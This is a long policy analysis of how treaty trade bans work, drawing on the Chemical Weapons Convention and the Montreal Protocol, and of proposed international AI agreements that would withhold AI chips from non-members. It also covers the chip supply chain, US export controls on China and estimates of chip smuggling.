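After joining the convention, Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. By the following year the OPCW had verified that the declared stockpile had been destroyed. But Assad went on using chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). Joining had removed the immediate threat of air strikes, and he had kept part of what he promised to destroy.

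Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. That month the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in Syria. The new government agreed to cooperate, and in July 2026 the parties restored Syria's voting rights, which they had suspended in 2021. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, visited Damascus in October to mark the progress in clearing up the remains of Assad's chemical weapons program.

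Libya had also withheld part of its stockpile from its declaration. In 2004 it declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent. In November 2011 and February 2012, after Gaddafi's fall, it declared more, which brought the total to 26.3 tonnes. The added amount was small compared with Syria's, but both countries gave a fuller account only after the government that had joined the convention fell.

A ban on trade with non-parties cannot punish a member that cheats, and joining can make cheating easier. Once Syria was a member, other parties could legally sell it Schedule 2 chemicals for peaceful purposes. American opponents had warned of this in 1997. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted a "Poison for Peace" programme, comparing the treaty's promise of free chemical trade among members to the earlier spread of civilian nuclear technology. But William Reinsch, who ran American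 export controls, told the Senate committee that the treaty would not oblige the United States to relax its controls on Iran or Libya even if they ratified. Members may not help anyone make chemical weapons, so they can refuse a suspicious sale to another member. Many do so through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries that predates the treaty.

After Syria broke the rules, the parties could have restricted its trade, because the OPCW may suspend a member's trading rights as well as its vote, according to the Arms Control Association. But the rights NTI lists as suspended in 2021 were voting, standing for election to the Executive Council and holding office. The case therefore did not really test Barrett's argument that a treaty's trade threat must also cover members that cheat.

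A trade penalty would not have stopped all the attacks, because some of them used chlorine. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that chlorine is not on any of the three schedules, since industry uses it almost everywhere. Buying it is therefore ordinary trade, even though using it as a weapon is illegal. Sudan, another member, faces allegations that its army used chlorine in the country's civil war. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), the Executive Council is examining the allegations, and in November the parties approved a new group of African council members that did not include Sudan.

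## What trade bans have been proposed for AI agreements?

Researchers have proposed several AI agreements whose members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Some proposals would exempt a country from the ban only if it joins, while others would require it to pass an inspection. No government has adopted any of them. As of late 2026, national export controls keep AI chips from certain countries, and American AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments.

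### Chips for members only

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. Members could not train an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They would also have to declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and open it to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many small companies but almost no private individuals.

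Article VI of the draft contains the trade rules:

| Goods | Sale to another party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval is the default | Refusal is the default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the whole Executive Council | Refusal is the default |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

The agreement's technical body would have to approve any move of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for the most dangerous chemicals it covers, with 30 days' notice.

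The terms for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for much longer. A country could join, buy the equipment, build its own chip industry and then leave. The Executive Council would therefore judge how likely a buyer is to withdraw or to pass the equipment on. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block a sale between two other members. Neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts a new member's purchases in case it leaves.

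The last group of goods covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Article VI does not specify whether a phone that contains such a chip counts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to draw up a separate list to settle the same question about products that contain CFCs.

A country that joined could buy AI chips for permitted uses, such as running existing models. In a post on how the agreement would deal with non-parties, MIRI also suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes and giving poorer members technical help. Richer members would pay more of the cost, and under the draft only Executive Council members would fund the regular budget. But the post includes no figures, so a government could not yet tell whether the help would make up for what it gave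 up by joining.

An outsider could be sure of escaping the ban only by joining. Article VI makes refusal the default, so exceptions are possible, but it sets no test that an outsider could pass to earn one. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement on AI would avoid the problem that Taiwan's chemical companies face under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

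### Who decides, and what happens to a member that leaves

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has nearly the same trade rules but gives smaller states more influence. Each party has one vote at a yearly conference, and ten of the fifteen council seats are elected. In the November draft, by contrast, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. These vetoes might make the agreement easier for those two to accept, but a middle-sized country would have less reason to join, since it would get chips but almost no say over the rules.

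Withdrawal is a bigger problem for an agreement on chips than for one on CFCs, because chips keep working for years, while a country that leaves the Montreal Protocol soon uses up the CFCs it has bought. The earlier text therefore requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

A government that has decided to leave may not want to cooperate. The text relies on the threat of "protective actions", which the parties may take against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The parties would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans, and could go as far as sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

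Joining would therefore offer a country some protection from attack as well as access to chips. The notes in If Anyone Builds It combine the two, listing the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. If countries did join such an agreement, it would be hard to tell how many had done so for the chips rather than the protection. Military threats make the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention hard to interpret in the same way.

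### Chips for countries that pass inspection

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would make compliance the condition for buying chips. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties to that treaty may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to states found to comply with IAEA safeguards, which check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

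Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a new International AI Agency would set standards for developing the most advanced models and check whether countries followed them. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not take part in the agency or that failed its checks. A country that failed could ask to be reassessed once it had fixed the problem. Countries that passed could keep buying each new generation of chips. The agency would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI.

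Belfield's proposal would restrict far fewer goods than MIRI's. He cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Sales of phone and laptop processors could continue as before, so the ban would cost members less, which might make their threat more credible.

Exporting countries would refuse to sell chips only in the last of four steps. First, they would give each advanced chip an identity number and keep a register of owners. Second, they would record who was responsible for a chip at each stage and carry out random audits. Third, they would require security features on the chips, such as a way to check their location. Fourth, they would use access to chips to enforce the agency's standards. This order would let exporters find out whether they could track chips before they relied on doing so, but countries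 could buy chips for several years without meeting the standards.

Belfield acknowledges that countries without the required regulation might resent the scheme, as some resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting a few states keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to the rest. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might object. China might see the scheme as hostile, and he thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. He replies that export controls already deny China advanced chips, and the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. But China would have to trust an agency run by its rivals to judge it fairly.

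### Restricting imports as well

Before either of these proposals, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested restricting trade in both directions. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met international standards and the capacity to enforce them. Its laws might, for example, require licences for training runs above 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

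Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips, models and AI products to those countries. Certification would lift both restrictions, although exporters might still refuse to supply a certified country for other reasons. The organisation would also share safe AI technology and could monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff to do so.

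Certifying countries has an advantage for states with leading AI companies. Their own regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. American opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention raised the concern that its inspectors could learn such secrets. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a country could be certified while its armed forces built the kind of system that the standards were meant to control.

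Trager and colleagues add an option that would make the ban harder to abandon. A country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Normally, each state must find the political will to punish an outsider, and each would prefer to leave that to others. With the restrictions already in law, governments would instead have to act together to stop enforcing them. The Montreal Protocol is similar in that every party must apply its ban, as must any outsider that wants an exemption.

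The same rule would make it harder to get the first group of countries to agree. If an important market left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed. The option does not solve this reverse tipping-point problem.

The import restriction also resembles the ban on goods made with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's parties dropped because officials could not reliably detect such goods. A product designed with the help of an uncertified country's AI may likewise carry no trace of that AI. An online service from a known foreign company would be easier to identify.

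### Offering more than chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more emphasis on what members would receive. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

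The plan would withhold AI chips from non-members, and possibly large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access too. Membership would be open to most states willing to follow the rules, and members could agree on conditions for giving outsiders access.

In return, countries that stood to gain most from AI would have to help the others. O'Keefe suggests cheap access to AI models, computing power to run them, help with adapting them to local needs, and cash. He argues that recipient countries should say what would attract them, because no single package would suit everyone. He also thinks the offer would have to be ambitious, since China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

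He sees a risk in being generous, however, because a country could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Cash and temporary access to a model on someone else's computers carry less of this risk. The risk was also lower for the Multilateral Fund, because a factory converted to a CFC substitute was of little use for making more CFCs.

Trager and colleagues had expected leading AI states to adopt licensing or something close to it, which an international body could then coordinate, but states have not created such a body. Belfield had hoped to build on a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. That order had ended by September 2025, when Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) called it the "former" order in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They proposed a global system for pausing large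 training runs, using tools such as export controls, limits on chip production and licences.

### How the designs compare with the two treaties

| | Withheld from outsiders | How to be spared | Import restrictions | Offered to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Controlled substances | Join, or prove compliance | Chemicals and six groups of products | Multilateral Fund, later deadlines for poorer countries |
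| Chemical Weapons Convention | Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | Join | Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | Trade, help against chemical attacks |
| Trager and colleagues | Chips, models and AI products | Pass certification | Goods with uncertified AI in their supply chain | Market access, monitoring services, shared technology |
| O'Keefe | Chips, possibly cloud computing and weights | Join and comply | None | Model access, computing power, training, cash |
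| Belfield | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | Take part in the agency and comply | None | Chips, research, shared benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Join | None in Article VI | Supervised chips, permitted AI uses |

MIRI's post also proposes a ban on importing AI services from non-parties. MIRI worries that companies not bound by safety rules could undercut companies in member states, which would then press their governments to stay out of the agreement.

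A membership test is easy to apply, since an exporter needs only a list of parties. But it does nothing about a member that cheats, such as Syria under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a compliance test, a country would lose its chips when it failed an inspection, whether or not it was a member. This is closer to the threat against cheating members that Barrett recommends. MIRI's draft applies a membership test first, but it also requires inspections of how members use their chips and allows sanctions against violators.

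Someone would have to judge whether each country complies. The Montreal Protocol's parties could judge an outsider largely from its production and trade figures, whereas an AI inspector would have to find out what thousands of chips had been computing. Exporters would also have a reason to be lenient with a large customer. If the inspecting body never failed an important country, access to trade would in practice depend on membership rather than compliance.

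The incentive to join also changes differently over time. The Montreal Protocol gave new members access to CFCs that all members had promised to give up, so this benefit shrank as the deadlines approached. Members of the proposed AI agreements would keep using chips for permitted purposes, while outsiders would miss each new generation of chips. If outsiders could not find substitutes, the pressure on them to join might grow.

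None of the AI proposals includes a promise like the Multilateral Fund's to pay "agreed incremental costs". O'Keefe comes closest by suggesting cash, but he doesn't say who would qualify or how much they would get. An AI agreement might need to settle these details before it could attract countries that hold out for money, as India and China did with the Montreal Protocol.

MIRI's draft handles updates to its lists more like the Chemical Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol. Its technical body could propose new definitions and limits, which either leading country could veto, and urgent changes could take effect immediately for 30 days. Members would not have to ratify each change, so none could become a non-party for newly listed chips by not ratifying.

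A treaty to limit AI need not include a trade ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) takes some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the Convention's special rules for trade with non-parties. The draft treaty would forbid members from transferring AI systems above its limit to anyone, and they would share the benefits of safer systems. A non-party could still buy chips from members and train a system above the limit itself, unless individual members chose to stop the sales.

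### What exists in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment have joined in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the American controls already limit China's access to computing power. The controls withhold goods as a trade ban on non-parties would, but there is no AI agreement that China could join to end them.

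In January 2025, the United States issued the "diffusion rule," a worldwide system for allocating chips that restricted exports to some countries and capped shipments to others (Turkel, *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*). The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of country tiers and using chips to make deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. Such deals could attach conditions to chips without a treaty, but each country would negotiate its own terms, and a later president could change them.

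*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, none of which restrict whom the companies trade with. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It therefore cannot oblige anyone to stop trading with outsiders, and foreign governments cannot join it.

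Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a possible deal between two states, such as the United States and China, which could include limits on training, inspections of each other's facilities and coordinated export controls. The export controls could become a restriction on non-parties if the two states agreed to refuse chips to anyone else who trained above the limit.

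That deal looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. MIRI's draft cannot start without both the United States and China. Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans could begin with the United States and its allies, which already coordinate their chip controls, but China would then start as a non-party.

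## Would withholding AI chips put enough pressure on outsiders?

Withholding AI chips would hurt any country that wants a large AI industry and can't make the chips itself, which means almost every country except China. It would do much less to a government that only wants to run a stolen model, because eight chips can hold one. The closest real test is the American export controls on China. They have helped keep China's computing power far below America's, but smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into the country. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects to ship about 1.5 million of its own in 2026.

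### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that etches them into silicon. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands can build them. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which stores a model's weights and delivers them quickly to the processor. Finally, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side and connects them with thousands of tiny wires, a step called packaging.

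Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks computing power, names the main suppliers at each step:

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use; also Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | United States, except Huawei (China) |
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind | Netherlands |
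| Fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |

By late 2025 the five designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck on output from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory was probably the main one by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A newcomer would therefore have struggled to buy either, even without a ban.

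Belfield compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip ban therefore needs the cooperation of far fewer governments than nuclear export controls do.

### Which states the first coalition needs

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would all have to take part, and probably Japan, which supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials. Together they could stop almost all sales of advanced AI chips. The Montreal Protocol's first members had to account for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but a chip coalition could start with a few suppliers and still make joining the better choice for countries that have no other source.

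How much each supplier matters depends on what the outsider lacks. China can fabricate processors, though not the best ones, but it is very short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. A ban aimed at China would therefore be much weaker if South Korea stayed out, even if every other supplier joined. A country with no chip factories would gain nothing from Korean memory alone, because it would have no processors to attach the memory to.

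The pressure would also depend on whether China joined, as Scher and colleagues propose. If it did, other countries would lose their only alternative supplier; otherwise, it could sell them Huawei's chips. Chinese companies want most of those chips for themselves, but a government friendly to China might need only a few. Eight thousand chips would be about half a percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

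Members would lose fairly little for now by withholding chips. AI companies want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia could sell most of the withheld chips to other buyers. That makes the threat more credible than a threat to withhold goods in surplus. But chipmakers can still be tempted to sell to outsiders during a shortage. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia's then chief executive Jensen Huang lobbied for months for permission to sell a more powerful chip to China.

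The pressure would also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Many have no large data centres and don't plan to build any, so a chip ban would have little direct effect on them.

### Taiwan

If members had to refuse trade with every non-party, they would cut off their own supply of chips. Taiwan cannot join most treaties, for the same reason it cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a literal ban, ASML could not sell lithography machines to TSMC, and South Korean companies could not send TSMC the memory it packages with Nvidia's processors. If the ban also covered imports, Nvidia could not receive the finished chips.

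The Chemical Weapons Convention can treat Taiwan as an outsider because member countries can buy the restricted chemicals elsewhere. An AI agreement could not do the same until plants in other countries replaced TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan.

The treaty would therefore need a special rule for Taiwan before the ban began. One option is the inspection arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest, modelled on Taiwan's nuclear safeguards. Another is an exemption for non-parties that comply, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, if the text lets a government that is not a recognised state qualify. Negotiators could also copy the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory" rather than a state. Beijing accepted that wording for trade, but it might object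 to giving Taipei a formal role in controlling the world's most important chips. If the United States and China led the coalition, Beijing could block the rule.

Taiwan would also have a good deal of bargaining power. If it refused inspections, the other members could hardly punish it by stopping trade, since they would lose more chips than it would.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

To run a model, its user must fit the weights into the memory of a group of chips. The minimum number of chips is

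parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

where a parameter is one of the model's weights. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them provide 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the model and leaves 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

Chinese chips would also have enough memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, so eight provide 1,024, which is just enough. The larger version of its newer Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, so eight provide 1,152.

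Companies don't publish the size of their leading models, and some may be much bigger than a trillion parameters. A model with five trillion parameters would need 36 H200s. But a user can round the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, and then a trillion-parameter model fits on four H200s.

Eight chips are also fast enough for one user. The chips read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Eight Ascend 950DTs can read a total of 32,000 gigabytes a second, so a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights could produce at most 32 tokens a second, which is faster than people normally read. Many models can run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token, and one read of the weights can serve several users.

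None of this is expensive for a government. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, so eight would cost $272,000, plus the rest of the server. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a cluster exempt from inspection could hold a stolen model with a trillion parameters.

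### What it takes to use a model widely or train the next one

Serving many people takes far more chips. Suppose that eight chips can serve 100 users or AI agents at once. (An agent is a model working through a task on its own.) The figure of 100 is invented, and the real one depends on the model, the length of the tasks and how well the operator has set up the system. The number of chips is then

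8 × users or agents at the same time ÷ 100

| Use | Users or agents at once | Chips | Cost at $34,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small office or laboratory | 100 | 8 | $272,000 |
| A large team of agents | 10,000 | 800 | $27 million |
| A popular public service | 1 million | 80,000 | $2.7 billion |

A service with a million people online at once may have many millions of customers a day. On these assumptions, it would need about as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the processing power of 81,000 H100 chips and puts its cost at $6.4 billion.

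Training is even further out of reach for someone with eight chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the United States required developers to report a run under its 2023 order, would then take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × number of chips) seconds

That is 29 days with 100,000 chips, or about 990 years with eight. American companies now have much more than 100,000 chips in one place. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

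A chip ban can limit how many people use a stolen model and how soon the thief trains a better one, but it cannot prevent a state from possessing and running the model. It also may not stop every dangerous use. Ten thousand AI agents looking for flaws in other countries' software might need only 800 chips, which a smuggler could supply. Adapting a stolen model to a new purpose also takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

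### What the United States withheld from China

The American controls show how many chips a group of suppliers can keep from a large and determined buyer. China could not end them by joining an agreement, so they can't show whether a state would join one to get chips.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and covers more chips |
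| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, after which China restricts imports |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider applications to export the more powerful H200 one by one |
| August 2026 | China lets in its first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia reports that it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

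US policy on selling AI chips to China reversed direction several times. Before April 2025, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, and the United States eventually approved ten Chinese companies. A government has less reason to make concessions if it expects a ban to end anyway, so a treaty with a fixed rule might give outsiders a clearer incentive to join.

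By 2026 the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle to sales. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. In August, China began to let in limited numbers of H200s for companies including ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most outside mainland China.

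Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so those chips have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

Beijing is already turning the chips away, which is a serious problem for the idea that withholding them would bring China into an agreement. Threatening to withhold something a government is already refusing can't put much pressure on it. The chips would still be useful to China, since its companies want more computing power than they have. AsiaOne explains Beijing's restrictions as an attempt to reduce dependence on American technology. The government seems willing to accept a shortage now to avoid giving the United States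 leverage over it later, and a treaty that used chips to apply pressure would strengthen that motive.

### Smuggling

Smugglers buy chips through a company in a country that is allowed to import them, then send them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

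The estimate combines two methods. For the first, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, and got 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and got 700,000. The two results roughly agree, as they should, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and find a buyer in China. The range is still wide because both methods rely on guesses about undetected smuggling.

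Other researchers have lower estimates. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, according to the center's announcement (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for that year and also reports the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

The smallest case in Epoch AI's collection involves a college student and six chips. In the largest, a US indictment alleges that people working for the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers that company ordered went on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth that arrived. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* also reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in California.

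Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. In December 2026, American prosecutors accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

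Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have found that such mismatches can have innocent causes, but this one is unusually large.

The United States responded by restricting sales to countries on the smuggling routes. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule also restricts chip sales to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing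 power to Chinese companies.

A treaty might do better at stopping smuggling. If Malaysia and Singapore were parties, their customs officers would have a duty to stop chips from reaching non-parties, and both countries would risk losing their own supply if they neglected it. But they would have to pass laws and pay for inspections, which many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were slow to do. The non-party itself would not help stop the smuggling. In China, for example, selling smuggled chips is legal, and reporters have found more than 70 dealers there.

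### Did the controls slow China down or speed up its chipmakers?

Supporters of the controls point to how little computing power China can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

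The controls contribute to this gap in two ways. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors on a given area as TSMC does. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many chips Huawei can finish. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

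The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result even with generous assumptions about Chinese factories. It expected Huawei's computing output, as a share of Nvidia's, to fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any.

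Prices also suggest that the controls have made chips scarce. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers would probably not pay that much if they could get something as good at home.

The argument that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking rests partly on Huawei's growing sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the company expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion home market in 2030. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly to copy them, and has set up its own company to build such tools.

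Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Nobody outside the company seems to know which part, and some stages of training need far less computing power than others. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones.

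Both sides can be right. The controls probably reduced the computing power available to China and also gave its chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. It is unclear how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened without the controls. China was building up the industry years before 2022. It also kept favouring its own chips after the United States offered to sell the H200, which counts against the idea that more American sales would have kept it dependent on American chips. But Beijing may have learned from three years of controls not to rely on that offer.

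It is harder to show that the controls slowed Chinese AI itself. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind American companies, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power might suggest. Smuggled chips, rented chips, answers copied from American models and better training methods could all have helped narrow the gap. A chip shortage may affect how many people can use Chinese models more than how good the models are. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices in China could also explain that.

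Huawei's weaker chips would hold China back less if it were running a stolen model than if it were training its own. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and at Epoch AI's rough prices, Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's much more powerful B300 in memory speed per dollar. Huawei's expected output for 2026 includes about 1.18 million chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each. In groups of eight, these could hold more than 140,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Few other outsiders could build a chip industry as China has, because it took years of work, huge subsidies and a home market large enough to support it.

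### Chips that outsiders already have

A ban would take time to hurt an outsider that already has chips, because they last for years. Epoch AI found that developers were still training leading models on a typical chip design 3.9 years after its release, and chips can run models for even longer.

The old chips do lose ground to newer ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at the same rate, an outsider that starts with 10% of it, receives no more and loses none will have this share after t years:

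10% ÷ 2.5^t

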